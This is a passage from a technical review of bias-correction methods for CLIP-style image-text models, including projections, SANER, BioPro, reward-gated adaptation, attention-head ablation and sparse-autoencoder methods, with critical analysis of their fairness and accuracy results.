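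The results appear to favor correcting both images and text. On Flickr30K, the closed-form method's MaxSkew was 0.134 when it corrected only images, 0.133 when it corrected only text and 0.118 when it corrected both. On CelebA, the largest gap was 41.7, 41.1 and 40.1 points, respectively.

But applying a partial correction to both the query and the picture amounts to a stronger correction. If each keeps 39% of its inside part, gender's contribution to their dot product shrinks to 0.39², or 15%. Correcting either side alone leaves 39%, which would explain why the image-only and text-only results are nearly identical. A text-only correction that kept 15% of the signal might therefore work as well as the two-sided one, but Lian and colleagues don't report that test. A second full projection would add almost nothing, because the first has already removed the whole inside part.

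Other results also weaken the case for the two-sided method. With BLIP on Flickr30K, the plain text projection reached a MaxSkew of 0.088, almost as low as the two-sided method's 0.084. Chuang and colleagues had concluded that correcting text alone was enough for robust classifiers and fair generators, although their results varied a lot between encoders.

Correcting images should help most when they contain a bias that the text doesn't share. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) found more bias in the image encoder of CLIP but in the text encoder of PaliGemma2, a newer image-text model, so the side that needs more correction may depend on the model. The closed-form method derives its subspace entirely from text prompts, so it isn't well suited to finding bias specific to images. If Zhang and colleagues are right that the two sides have different biases, some of the bias in the images lies outside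 that subspace, and no choice of $\alpha$ will remove it.

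## Deciding which queries to correct, and testing on unfamiliar images

Nearly all the methods so far correct every query. This can erase a gender that the user asked for, and it can also harm queries unrelated to people. Projecting out gender prompts removes whatever they have in common, even from the text embedding for "goldfish". In figures that Han and colleagues list for CLIP ViT-B/16, this lowers accuracy on ImageNet's object classes from 68.3% to 65.1%, while the other two rival methods in that comparison lose only 0.3 to 0.5 points.

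One remedy is to correct only the queries that need it, which requires some way of telling them apart.

### SANER: learning to change only neutral sentences

*SANER* adds a small network after CLIP's text encoder. The network must be trained first, so this is not purely a test-time method, but training took only five hours on one graphics processor and used no attribute labels.

The training data are 170,624 COCO pictures with captions that mention people. From a caption such as "A woman is eating salad", a program with a word list makes a neutral version ("A person is eating salad") and one version for each gender. If $z$ is CLIP's embedding of the neutral version and $r$ is the new network, the corrected embedding is

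$$h=z+r(z)$$

One training loss makes $h$ equally similar to the female and male versions. Two others use the original caption, which includes the gendered word, and keep its corrected embedding close to CLIP's embedding and matched to the caption's image. The network therefore learns to change sentences about a "person" but not sentences about a "woman".

When the model is in use, every text passes through the network. No separate step decides which queries to correct, so selectivity depends entirely on how well the network has learned to distinguish those queries from the rest.

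*SANER* seems to have learned well to preserve the gender named in a prompt. When Stable Diffusion 2.1 used the corrected text encoder, every picture showed the named gender. With the text projection, only 58% of pictures for "female" prompts and 79% for "male" prompts showed the named gender. For prompts that named no gender, *SANER* reduced the majority gender's average share from about 86% to 78%, while the projection reduced it to 83%.

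In FairFace searches for occupations, gender MaxSkew fell from 0.337 to 0.145, whereas the projection raised it to 0.374. Race MaxSkew fell from 0.574 to 0.457, and age MaxSkew only from 1.211 to 1.126. ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 65.4% to 65.2%. With half of the training captions, gender MaxSkew for occupations fell only to 0.194.

### BioPro: a threshold for captions

A captioning program shouldn't guess the gender of someone seen from behind, but there is little reason to leave gender out when the picture makes it clear. In *BioPro*, Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to separate these cases with an explicit threshold. They work on LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, and correct its joint internal representation $h$ of the image and prompt.

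To find the gender directions, they take 5,000 pairs of synthetic pictures that are alike except for the person's gender and subtract one representation from the other in each pair. A singular value decomposition, which is closely related to principal component analysis, then gives the main directions of difference. With the first $k$ of these as the columns of $U$, the correction is the familiar projection:

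$$h'=(I-UU^\top)h$$

The main test uses $k=2$. Before projecting, the method checks how large the component of $h$ along the first direction is. Pictures with a clearly visible gender tend to have a larger component, so the method corrects only pictures below a threshold $\delta$. Let $p_n$ and $p_e$ be the distributions of this component for pictures with unclear and clear gender. The threshold maximizes

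$$\int_0^{\delta}p_n\,dx+\lambda\int_{\delta}^{\infty}p_e\,dx$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p_n(\delta)=\lambda\,p_e(\delta)$. The main test uses $\lambda=3$, so if pictures of clear and unclear gender are equally common, a picture at the threshold is three times as likely to be of unclear gender as of clear gender.

The table shows the percentage of LLaVA-1.5 captions that contained a gendered word, for COCO pictures that annotators had sorted by whether the person's gender was visible. Ideally, the number in the first column is low and the number in the second is unchanged.

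| Correction | Gender unclear | Gender clear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 80.3 |
| SFID | 35.5 | 79.7 |
| Instruction in the prompt (better of two at reducing guesses) | 16.3 | 54.9 |
| BioPro, every picture corrected | 20.3 | 61.9 |
| BioPro with the threshold | 23.0 | 68.7 |

The threshold keeps 13.2 of the 15.9 points of benefit but prevents only 6.8 of the 18.4 points of unwanted loss, so the size of one component is a rather poor guide to whether a person's gender is visible. According to the formula, a larger $\lambda$ should lower the threshold and leave more pictures uncorrected, but raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 4 reduced gendered words in both columns. Perhaps the code applies $\lambda$ to the other term.

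For image generation, Lin and colleagues drop the threshold and add a calibration term. If $P_\perp$ is the projection and the columns of $Z_f$ and $Z_m$ are embeddings of female and male prompts, they minimize

$$\|P-P_\perp\|^2+\lambda_g\|PZ_f-Z_m\|^2$$

which pushes female prompts towards male ones. A second matrix does the opposite. On ten strongly stereotyped occupations, the majority gender's average share in pictures from the generator FLUX.1-dev fell from 93.2% to 67.8%. Projection without calibration reached only 92.1%, and BendVLM 88.6%. When the prompt named a gender, only 0.2% of BioPro's pictures showed the wrong one.

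So the correction can be strong without erasing an explicit request, at least in FLUX. But someone has to know which way each neutral prompt leans before choosing a matrix, which is easy for ten occupations picked for their stereotypes but not for arbitrary user prompts.

### Reward-gated adaptation: when the gate opens

The method of Han and colleagues, published in July 2026, makes the decision for each query as it arrives. It first finds the picture $y^*$ that best matches the query $q$. It then compares the similarity $S(q,y^*)$ with the picture's average similarity to a set $A$ of prompts such as "a photo of a female person". The gate opens, and the query gets a fairness correction, if

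$$S(q,y^*)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}S(a,y^*)<0.02$$

Suppose the best picture for "a photo of a doctor" has a similarity of 0.26 to the query, 0.27 to the male prompt and 0.22 to the female prompt. The average for the two prompts is 0.245, which is 0.015 below the similarity to the query, so the gate opens. If the best picture for "a photo of a fire engine" has a similarity of 0.30 to the query and an average of 0.17 to the prompts, the difference is 0.13 and the gate stays closed.

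The test that Han and colleagues call "bias sensitivity" works more like a test of whether a query is about people. It averages over the groups instead of comparing them, so it doesn't measure whether the query favours one gender, and a query whose results were already balanced would open the gate too.

The reported error rates are very low. The gate opened for 99.9% of UTKFace queries, 99.8% of FACET queries and 0.1% of ImageNet queries. The error rates assume that every query in the first two datasets needs correcting and no ImageNet query does, so they mostly show that the gate can separate collections of people from collections of objects. Ordinary searches include many cases in between, such as "a wedding" or "a kitchen".

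The mistakes that Han and colleagues illustrate are of this kind. On FACET, the gate sometimes stayed closed because objects or scenery dominated the best match. On ImageNet, it opened for a cake with human figurines on it and for a picture with bystanders in the background. The right threshold also depends on the model, so it has to be set again for a new model with some validation data. With BLIP, the threshold of 0.02 opened the gate for only 86.2% of UTKFace queries and for 8.1% of ImageNet queries.

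### Measuring balance instead of removing a direction

Once the gate is open, the method uses an attribute subspace to measure how balanced the results are. Unlike the projection methods, it doesn't remove that subspace from any embedding.

The subspace comes from the average embedding $\mu_c$ of each group in a labelled source dataset. Han and colleagues subtract the mean of these averages and keep every principal component of the differences (one for gender and at most four for UTKFace's race labels). They take the 1,024 best matches for the query and project each one, along with the group averages, into the subspace. If $d_{kc}$ is the squared distance there between picture $k$ and group $c$, the picture's degree of membership in the group is

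$$\alpha_c^{(k)}=\frac{\exp(-d_{kc}/\gamma)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(-d_{kc'}/\gamma)},\qquad \gamma=0.25$$

The average of these memberships over the 1,024 pictures, $p_c$, estimates the group's share of the results. With $C$ groups, each picture then gets a score for how much it adds to the imbalance:

$$b_k=\sum_{c}\alpha_c^{(k)}\left(p_c-\frac1C\right)$$

For example, if the estimated shares are 70% men and 30% women, a picture with a membership of 0.9 in the male group scores 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.16, and a picture with a membership of 0.9 in the female group scores −0.16.

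The reward for each picture combines this with how well it fits the query:

$$r_k=(s_k-\bar s)-\lambda b_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the similarity between picture and query according to a separate, fixed CLIP model (with negative values set to zero), and $\bar s$ is its average over the candidates. The weight $\lambda$ is 1,000. The averages of different groups lie close together in CLIP's space, so real memberships are probably much closer to even than in the example, and this large weight has less effect than it would there. If the gate is closed, the second term disappears.

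The final step changes the query's own encoder. The method turns the similarities into probabilities $\pi(y\mid q)$ over the whole collection, with a softmax like the one in CLIP's training, and takes a few gradient steps to reduce

$$-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}r_k\ln\pi(y_k\mid q)$$

Each step moves the query closer to pictures with a positive reward and away from pictures with a negative one. The system takes ten steps over 1,024 pictures when the gate is open, and three steps over ten pictures when it is closed. After answering the query, the system restores the encoder's original weights so that one query's correction can't affect the next.

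### From UTKFace faces to FACET's full scenes

Han and colleagues built the subspace from UTKFace and tested it on UTKFace, FairFace and FACET's photographs of people at work and play. The table shows MaxSkew with ViT-B/16. Joint V-L is Zhang and colleagues' method, which requires training.

| Method | Gender, UTKFace | Gender, FairFace | Gender, FACET | Age, UTKFace | Age, FairFace | Age, FACET |
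|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.478 | 0.421 | 0.657 | 0.744 |
| CLIP-clip | 0.070 | 0.133 | 0.459 | 0.393 | 0.643 | 0.745 |
| Text projection | 0.179 | 0.161 | 0.460 | 0.578 | 0.777 | 0.635 |
| Joint V-L | 0.048 | 0.101 | 0.456 | 0.414 | 0.606 | 0.746 |
| Reward-gated | 0.051 | 0.080 | 0.053 | 0.151 | 0.641 | 0.742 |

The gender correction seems to transfer very well. Even with a subspace derived from cropped faces, the method almost eliminates the skew on FACET, while every other method leaves it near 0.46. With FairFace as the source, the skew is higher, at 0.114, but the result is still notable because the most predictive coordinates for gender differ so much between FairFace and FACET.

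But most of the contrast on FACET seems to come from the score's definition of fairness. Han and colleagues' reward targets equal shares, and their scores appear to measure skew against equal shares too. Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) report in *FACET* that annotators perceived 67% of the people as male, 21% as female, and most of the rest as unclear. Men are therefore about 76% of those with a binary label, and a random selection would have a MaxSkew of ln(0.76/0.5), or about 0.42. A method that removed all gender information from its queries could still score 0.42, which is close to the rivals' scores of 0.46.

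The choice of target can reverse the ranking. A query with a MaxSkew of 0.478 against equal shares of men and women returns about 81% of one gender. If these are men, its skew against FACET's shares is about 0.06. A query with a MaxSkew of 0.053 against equal shares returns at least 47% women from a pool that is 24% women, so its skew against FACET's shares is about 0.68. The reward-gated method therefore succeeds at showing men and women equally, which may be what a user browsing for "a smart person" should see, but the result is much weaker evidence that it removes stereotypes better than the other methods.

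The age results support this reading of the scores. About 70% of the people in FACET with an age label are in the middle group of three, so a random selection would score about 0.74, almost the same as plain CLIP and most of the corrected versions. The reward-gated method doesn't change that mix. Han and colleagues suggest that age depends on fine facial detail, which is often lost in photographs taken from a distance. This can't fully explain the result, because age MaxSkew also barely fell on FairFace's close-up faces. With ViT-B/32, it fell from 0.617 to 0.385 on FairFace but again barely changed on FACET (0.752 to 0.741).

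Several of the scores for plain CLIP and Joint V-L exactly match Zhang and colleagues' results, so Han and colleagues probably copied them. If so, any difference between the two papers in queries or in the choice of FACET pictures would affect the comparison, although it would have to be large to explain the whole gap for gender.

Race has no comparable transfer test. Gustafson and colleagues didn't label race in FACET because they don't consider it visually salient, and they warn against using skin tone as a substitute. When the source and test data both came from UTKFace, the reward-gated method reduced race MaxSkew from 0.575 to 0.150 with ViT-B/16, compared with 0.378 for Joint V-L. With ViT-B/32, it reduced MaxSkew from 0.698 to 0.351, but the text projection did slightly better (0.317). On FairFace with ViT-B/16, the reward-gated method reached 0.372 and Joint V-L reached 0.353.

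### Balanced in the top 1,000, but perhaps not at the top

The method balances the 1,024 top-ranked pictures, and MaxSkew is calculated on the top 1,000, so the method optimizes almost exactly what the test measures, on the same pictures. This is legitimate because the method uses no labels from the test collection, but users rarely look at 1,000 results.

NDKL gives more weight to the top of the list, and its results for ViT-B/32 on UTKFace are less favourable. NDKL rose from 0.032 to 0.038 for gender, from 0.253 to 0.283 for age and from 0.213 to 0.281 for race, while MaxSkew fell for all three. The first results probably became somewhat less balanced even though the full 1,000 became more balanced. With ViT-B/16, NDKL fell for all three attributes, though only from 0.229 to 0.226 for age. On FACET, gender NDKL fell with both encoders, so the gain in balance there extends beyond the lower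 ranks.

### Whose accuracy is it?

Han and colleagues report that fairness and accuracy improve together. In the gender test with ViT-B/16, ImageNet accuracy rose from 68.3% to 70.4%. For ViT-B/32 the rise was larger, from 63.4% to 69.8%. However, the fixed model that supplies the similarity reward is always ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP with an accuracy of 75.6%. Han and colleagues also tested a reward model of the same size as the model being corrected:

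| Model being corrected | Reward model | Gender MaxSkew, UTKFace | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None (plain CLIP) | 0.114 | 68.31 |
| ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 | 0.050 | 68.74 |
| ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | 0.051 | 70.38 |
| ViT-B/32 | None (plain CLIP) | 0.066 | 63.39 |
| ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/32 | 0.057 | 64.18 |
| ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | 0.054 | 69.76 |
| ViT-L/14 | None (plain CLIP) | 0.185 | 75.55 |
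| ViT-L/14 | ViT-L/14 | 0.055 | 75.67 |

The fairness gain doesn't depend on using a larger reward model, but most of the accuracy gain does. The larger model, ViT-L/14, accounts for about four fifths of the accuracy gain for ViT-B/16 and seven eighths for ViT-B/32. With a reward model of equal size, accuracy rises by only 0.1 to 0.8 points.

The accuracy gain doesn't come from the fairness step either. *Test-Time Adaptation with CLIP Reward for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the similarity reward and used it without debiasing. A more elaborate version of the method, which also compares many altered copies of each picture, raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet from 66.7% to 74.9%. The larger reward model scores 73.4%, so the smaller model does more than copy it.

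In Han and colleagues' test with age as the target, the similarity reward alone gave an ImageNet accuracy of 70.41%, and the full method gave 70.36%. But the similarity reward alone also raised age MaxSkew on UTKFace from plain CLIP's 0.421 to 0.604. It made the results of queries about people less balanced, and the balancing reward had to undo this. The full method improves both fairness and accuracy only because the gate applies different rewards to different queries.

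The best evidence for having a gate comes from Han and colleagues' test of applying the balancing reward to every query. Age MaxSkew was about as low as with the gate (0.149 against 0.151), but ImageNet accuracy fell sharply to 54.0%.

A combined score can make it unclear whether a gain comes from higher accuracy or lower skew. Zhang and colleagues' ABLE score is the harmonic mean of ImageNet accuracy and $e^{-\text{MaxSkew}}$. For gender with ViT-B/16, the reward-gated method raises it from 77.4 to 80.9 out of 100. The score would have reached 79.5 if accuracy had stayed the same, so about two fifths of the increase comes from higher accuracy, which is mostly due to the larger model, ViT-L/14. Anyone able to run ViT-L/14 could search with it directly, since it is five points more accurate than the adapted ViT-B/16, and the same method reduces its gender MaxSkew from 0.185 to 0.055.

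### Named genders, several attributes and cost

The gate doesn't prevent the correction of queries that name a gender. "A photo of a male doctor" is close to the prompts in $A$, so the gate opens and the balancing reward works against the request. On FACET, Han and colleagues found that the share of pictures with the requested gender fell from 69.2% to 67.2% in the top ten and from 64.9% to 62.3% in the top 50. Without the similarity reward, the share in the top ten fell to 53.2%.

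The small loss is reassuring, but plain CLIP's results didn't match the requested gender very well to begin with. If the test used as many male as female queries, random pictures would match about half the time, and the correction would remove roughly a tenth of CLIP's advantage over chance in the top ten results and a sixth in the top 50. A word list like the one in *SANER* could catch most of these queries before they reach the gate.

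The method can balance several attributes at once by treating each combination, such as Black women, as its own group. On UTKFace, this lowered gender MaxSkew from 0.114 to 0.072 and race MaxSkew from 0.575 to 0.381. Targeting one attribute alone lowered MaxSkew further, to 0.051 for gender and 0.150 for race. Han and colleagues expect the estimates to get worse as the number of combinations grows.

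The main practical drawback of the reward-gated method is that it is slow. On one A6000 graphics processor, plain CLIP with ViT-B/16 took 4.5 milliseconds per query. The reward-gated method took 111 milliseconds with the gate closed, about 25 times as long, and 467 with it open, about 104 times as long. Han and colleagues expect the average to be near the lower figure because most general queries leave the gate closed, but in a collection of portraits nearly every query would open it. As with BendVLM, a search engine could store the corrections for common text queries, but it would have to recompute them when the collection changed substantially, because each correction depends on the pictures in the collection.

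## Changing attention heads and sparse features inside the encoder

Most of the corrections described so far change an embedding after the encoder has computed it. Some researchers think this is too late, because the encoder has already mixed gender with other attributes. In the tests in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, for example, removing age also removed much of the gender information. These researchers look for parts of the computation that handle gender separately, and change only those. The candidates are attention heads, which are already in the model, and sparse features, which an extra network extracts.

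### What one attention head adds

A Vision Transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a vector. An additional vector, the class token, becomes the image embedding. In every layer, several attention heads each compute a weight for every patch and add the weighted sum of information from the patches to the class token. A small neural network then adds its output. A ViT-L/14 has 24 layers with 16 heads each, or 384 heads in total.

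Since each step only adds something, the embedding (before rescaling) is a sum:

$$e=e_0+\sum_{l,h}c_{l,h}+\sum_l m_l$$

Here $e_0$ is the starting vector, $c_{l,h}$ is the contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ is the contribution of the layer's small network. Each contribution can be projected into the joint embedding space, where its dot product with a text embedding shows, for example, how much a single head raises the score for "nurse".

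Mean ablation replaces a head's contribution with its average over a dataset, so the head no longer distinguishes one picture from another. This removes all the information the head contributes about a picture, including information unrelated to gender. An orthogonal projection instead removes a single direction, whichever head it came from.

*Debiasing CLIP with Neural Interventions* (ECIR 2026) uses labelled inputs to find attention heads that encode demographic information, then sets their output at the class token to zero or replaces it with a demographic prototype. According to the abstract, this significantly reduces gender and ethnicity bias in search and classification with no loss of performance.

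Whether the replacement is zero, an average or a fixed prototype should make little difference to search rankings if the later layers stay the same, because these options differ only by a constant vector.

### Choosing heads by the model's mistakes

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, choose attention heads by comparing a model's right and wrong answers. A later version of the paper appeared at ICML 2026 as *Locate then Correct*. The gender test uses generated pictures of men and women in 177 occupations. Each occupation is paired with one that has the opposite gender stereotype, such as "flight attendant" for "pilot".

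Using the most biased of 25 occupations set aside for this purpose, the method finds the attention head that contributes most to the choice between the two occupations for each picture. Heads that stand out more in wrong answers than in right ones count as gender heads, and those with the opposite pattern as occupation heads.

The method applies mean ablation to the gender heads and strengthens the occupation heads. For the second step, GPT-4o lists visual differences between the two occupations, and the text encoder turns each difference into a direction $u$ of length one. Each occupation head's contribution then becomes

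$$c'=c+(c\cdot u)\,u$$

which doubles its component along $u$.

The table shows the accuracy gap between men and women, in percentage points, for the ten occupations where each uncorrected model was most biased.

| Correction | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 54.7 | 67.7 |
| Calibrated text projection | 36.2 | 29.7 | 32.5 |
| Ablating gender heads only | 43.9 | 43.7 | 59.5 |
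| Strengthening occupation heads only | 18.2 | 24.8 | 30.3 |
| Both steps | 10.0 | 18.0 | 27.4 |
| Both steps on random heads | 30.5 | 35.3 | 33.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from strengthening the occupation signal. Ablating the gender heads alone helps less than applying both steps to random heads. The comparison is not quite fair, because the random heads also got the strengthening step, but it shows that a smaller gap is weak evidence of having found the right heads. Any disturbance would also be expected to shrink these gaps somewhat, because the ten occupations were picked for having extreme ones. Lower accuracy may explain part of the change too, but the table doesn't report accuracy.

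The head method and the calibrated projection perform about equally well over all the test occupations. For ViT-B/16, the head method reduces the average gap from 16.3 to 9.4 points, and the projection reduces it to 10.2. The projection is slightly better for the two larger models.

Ablating the gender heads chosen using generated pictures also lowered gender MaxSkew on FairFace photographs, from 0.313 to 0.168 with ViT-B/16 but only from 0.301 to 0.262 with ViT-L/14. The calibrated projection reached 0.214 with ViT-L/14.

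### Does CLIP show gender bias on CelebA?

Yeo and colleagues left out CelebA, the most common dataset for this kind of test, because they found no significant gender bias there in zero-shot CLIP. But in *SEM*, Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) do report such a bias. In their hair-colour test, worst-group accuracy was 13.6 points below average accuracy with ViT-B/16 and 9.0 points below with ViT-L/14.

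The disagreement may come from the models, since Yeo and colleagues used OpenCLIP and Guimard and colleagues used the original CLIP. It may also come from the measure. If the groups combine gender with hair colour, as is usual on CelebA, a model that is equally bad at recognizing blond men and blond women will show a gap between groups even though its accuracy doesn't differ by gender. Yeo and colleagues report no CelebA scores that would settle this, and their evidence on gender in classification comes entirely from generated pictures.

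### The same gender head in two studies

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) searched an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 for attention heads associated with gender and age, using 25,416 FACET photographs of people in 42 occupations. For each head and occupation, they averaged the head's contribution over the photographs and compared it with text embeddings for the occupation and for groups such as "woman" or "older person". A head became a candidate if its average contribution was clearly more similar to one group than to the others and had some similarity to the occupation.

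The bias measure was Cramér's V, averaged over the occupations with a significant difference. V is 0 when a person's gender has no association with the predicted occupation and 1 when the association is as strong as possible. Ablating four gender heads lowered V from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.3% to 64.7%. Ablating four random heads from the same layers left V at 0.381 on average.

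Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of thresholds for choosing heads and kept the one with the lowest V on the test pictures, so the choice was partly circular. But V varied by only about 0.002 across random sets of heads, so luck alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 0.019.

Comparing the two studies gives better evidence. Head 4 in the last layer had by far the largest effect, and Yeo and colleagues also found it to be the top gender head in their ViT-L/14, using a different method and different pictures. Ablating it raised the share of female doctors labelled "doctor" from 13.4% to 26.3%, and ablating all four heads raised it to 29.6%. The share for male doctors barely changed (37.2% to 38.3%). However, accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points because the model labelled more nurses as doctors. Yasser and colleagues therefore present ablation as a diagnostic tool rather than a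 remedy.

Age was much harder to locate. Ablating three age heads only lowered V for age from 0.224 to 0.222. Among guards, the occupation with the most age bias, V rose from 0.238 to 0.247.

The study also offers some evidence on how ablation affects attributes it doesn't target. Head 4 was on both the gender and age lists, and ablating the age heads lowered V for gender by 0.015, mostly because of that head. Ablating head 4 alone raised age bias among guards to 0.252, but this test includes only 29 older guards from FACET, and the drop in their accuracy reflects one fewer correct classification.

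### DeBiasLens: switching off features for a group

Sparse autoencoders, which Papadimitriou and colleagues used to study CLIP's concepts, can also help to correct an embedding. For an embedding $z$, the strengths of the features are

$$h=\text{ReLU}\big(W_e(z-b)\big)$$

Training determines $W_e$ and $b$, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. If one feature represented "female" and another represented "medical equipment", a correction could change the first without changing the second.

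An early attempt, *debiaSAE* (2024), steered a version of the image-text model PaliGemma 2 using 12 of its features, selected by hand for descriptions that mentioned fairness or gender equity. However, a feature that responds to fairness as a topic may have little to do with stereotypes.

DeBiasLens, by An and colleagues, selects features by group instead. It trains an autoencoder on the last layer of the image encoder, the text encoder or both. It needs attribute labels to select the features but not to train the autoencoder. A feature qualifies for a group if it is active in at least 90% of that group's examples and in less than 90% of every other group's. The method sets the strongest qualifying feature for each group to zero, rebuilds the vector, and mixes 60% of the result with 40% of the original.

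In FairFace searches with ViT-B/16, correcting the text encoder lowered gender MaxSkew from 0.335 to 0.162 for occupations and from 0.325 to 0.081 for negative phrases. BendVLM was better for occupations and about as good for negative phrases. With ViT-L/14, correcting the image encoder was more effective.

An and colleagues also switched off random features in the image encoder. This is the paper's most informative test because it measures all three attributes after a correction for each one. The table shows MaxSkew with the usual 60% mixture.

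| Features switched off | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.141 | 0.958 | 0.610 |
| Gender | 0.139 | 0.956 | 0.609 |
| Age | 0.138 | 0.832 | 0.591 |
| Race | 0.140 | 0.949 | 0.558 |

Switching off the gender features reduces gender skew no more than switching off random ones, so the improvement over plain CLIP must come almost entirely from passing the embedding through the autoencoder. Switching off the age and race features does have an effect beyond that of random features. This is the opposite of the pattern for attention heads, where gender was easier to locate than age.

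In this table, switching off the features for one attribute has small side effects on the others. With none of the original embedding in the mixture, switching off the age features raised race MaxSkew to 0.630, compared with 0.576 when random features were switched off. It also lowered gender skew from 0.106 to 0.092, perhaps because 40% of the age features leaned towards one gender. In the text encoder, switching off the gender features hardly affected age or race.

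The autoencoder may reduce skew partly by removing detail from the embeddings. An and colleagues trained it on faces, and when its output fully replaced the image embeddings, accuracy on ten easy object classes fell from 99.5% to 59.1%. The 60% mixture kept accuracy at 97.5%, but a harder test could show a larger loss.

### SEM, step by step

SEM (Sparse Embedding Modulation) adjusts every feature by a different amount instead of deleting a few. It works on the finished text embedding and needs no images. The main version has six steps:

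1. Train an autoencoder with 16,384 features on 8.5 million image captions. This takes about an hour and a half on one graphics processor.
2. Compute the features of 328 neutral sentences about varied scenes, and record the median strength $m_j$ of each feature $j$.
3. Give each feature a content score, $S_c(j)$, which is the share of the neutral sentences in which the feature is weaker than in the query.
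4. Write 20 prompts for each group, such as "A portrait of a man", and take each feature's median strength in each group. Compute the share of neutral sentences in which the feature is weaker than this median, and the same share for the other groups' prompts. Keep the smaller share. The bias score $S_b(j)$ is the highest result for any group.
5. Combine the scores and adjust the feature's strength in the query, $h_j$:

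$$M_j=\big(1+S_c(j)-S_b(j)\big)^2,\qquad h'_j=M_j\,h_j+(1-M_j)\,m_j$$

6. Rebuild the text embedding from the new strengths.

Suppose $m_j$ is zero, as it is for most features because few are active at once. In a search for "doctor", a feature for medical equipment might have a content score of 1 and a bias score of 0, so $M_j=4$ and its strength quadruples. A male feature with a content score of 0.5 and a bias score of 1 has $M_j=0.25$ and loses three quarters of its strength.

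If the male feature is stronger for "doctor" than for any neutral sentence, both scores are 1 and its strength doesn't change. So the formula reduces weak associations more than strong ones. A strong association still loses influence when the content features around it grow. The same rule should help preserve a gender that the user specifies.

### SEM compared with projection

Guimard and colleagues used BendVLM's search test with negative phrases and the usual hair-colour classification on CelebA. The first six rows of the table show MaxSkew, and the last two show worst-group accuracy in percent. The version with paraphrases computes the content score from ten rewordings of the query.

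| Test | None | Plain projection | Calibrated projection | SEM | SEM with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, FairFace, ViT-B/16 | 0.346 | 0.521 | 0.596 | 0.277 | 0.256 |
| Gender, FairFace, ViT-L/14 | 0.326 | 0.164 | 0.206 | 0.298 | 0.299 |
| Race, FairFace, ViT-B/16 | 0.795 | 0.818 | 0.787 | 0.749 | 0.749 |
| Race, FairFace, ViT-L/14 | 0.798 | 0.783 | 0.657 | 0.706 | 0.624 |
| Gender, CelebA, ViT-B/16 | 0.555 | 0.382 | 0.408 | 0.496 | 0.488 |
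| Gender, CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 0.536 | 0.355 | 0.266 | 0.481 | 0.490 |
| Hair colour, ViT-B/16 | 61.2 | 60.9 | 61.9 | 70.9 | 71.8 |
| Hair colour, ViT-L/14 | 78.0 | 78.5 | 81.4 | 82.4 | 82.0 |

SEM's main advantage in search is consistency. Guimard and colleagues also tested two ResNet encoders, bringing the total to 16 comparisons on FairFace and UTKFace. The plain projection increased MaxSkew in 12 of them, while SEM increased it in only two. But projection sometimes works much better than SEM, as it does for gender on CelebA and on FairFace with ViT-L/14.

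SEM also made searches for hair colour more accurate. With ViT-B/16, the share of correct pictures in the top 500 rose from 62.9% to 72.8%, compared with 65.9% for the plain projection. Without the content score, the share was 64.1% with ViT-B/16 and fell below that of plain CLIP with ViT-L/14. Boosting content explains much of SEM's advantage in accuracy, as it did for attention heads.

The doubt about DeBiasLens also applies to a version of SEM without bias prompts. It lowered KL divergence for gender on FairFace with ViT-B/16 from 0.139 to 0.088, but passing the paraphrases through the autoencoder without adjusting any feature lowered it further, to 0.078. For race, this SEM version lowered the divergence from 0.237 to 0.170, while taking the median of the paraphrases' ordinary CLIP embeddings, without the autoencoder, lowered it to 0.143.

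Guimard and colleagues corrected gender and race in separate tests and scored only the attribute they were correcting, so their results don't show how the correction affects other attributes. The same is true of Yeo and colleagues' gender tests.

### Is bias easier to separate inside the encoder?

Guimard and colleagues tested how well profession could be separated from gender and race, using texts such as "A photo of a female doctor". They trained one classifier to recognize 100 professions and a second to guess the gender from the first one's profession scores alone. With ViT-B/16, the second classifier was right 92.3% of the time when the first used CLIP embeddings and 80.0% when it used sparse features. For race, with seven groups, the figures were 95.7% and 75.5%.

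Sparse features therefore separate profession from gender and race better, but far from completely. Some of the gain may come from using 16,384 numbers instead of 512, which gives a classifier more ways to recognize a profession without using gender. A random expansion to the same size would have been a useful control.

SEM also learns its features from captions alone, so they may not match gender differences in images. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (Kaushik, 2026) describes the same split between image and text features that Papadimitriou and colleagues found.

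The attention-head results are better evidence that the location of an edit matters, but they show this more clearly for content than for bias. When Yeo and colleagues added their lists of visual differences to the whole image embedding, the gender gap in the ten worst occupations fell from 74.0 to 56.7 points with ViT-B/16. Adding the same lists only to the occupation heads reduced it to 18.2. Heads that carry bias but nothing useful are harder to find. Madasu, Lal and Howard conclude in *Pruning the Paradox* that CLIP's most informative heads both improve performance and amplify bias. In FACET, ablating the gender heads improved results for doctors but worsened them for nurses.

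SEM uses only the finished embedding, so its success doesn't show that methods need to intervene earlier in the encoder. For gender in image search, sparse features look more like another way to adjust the same embedding than a cleaner way to isolate bias. Information from labelled images makes a larger difference. In Guimard and colleagues' tests on FairFace with ViT-B/16, BendVLM, which uses such images, reached a gender MaxSkew of 0.105, compared with 0.277 for SEM. Applying SEM with paraphrases before BendVLM lowered gender MaxSkew only to 0.092, but it also lowered race MaxSkew from 0.494 to 0.436 and raised worst-group accuracy for hair colour from 68.4% to 74.7%.

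## Whether embedding bias predicts bias in captioning and question answering

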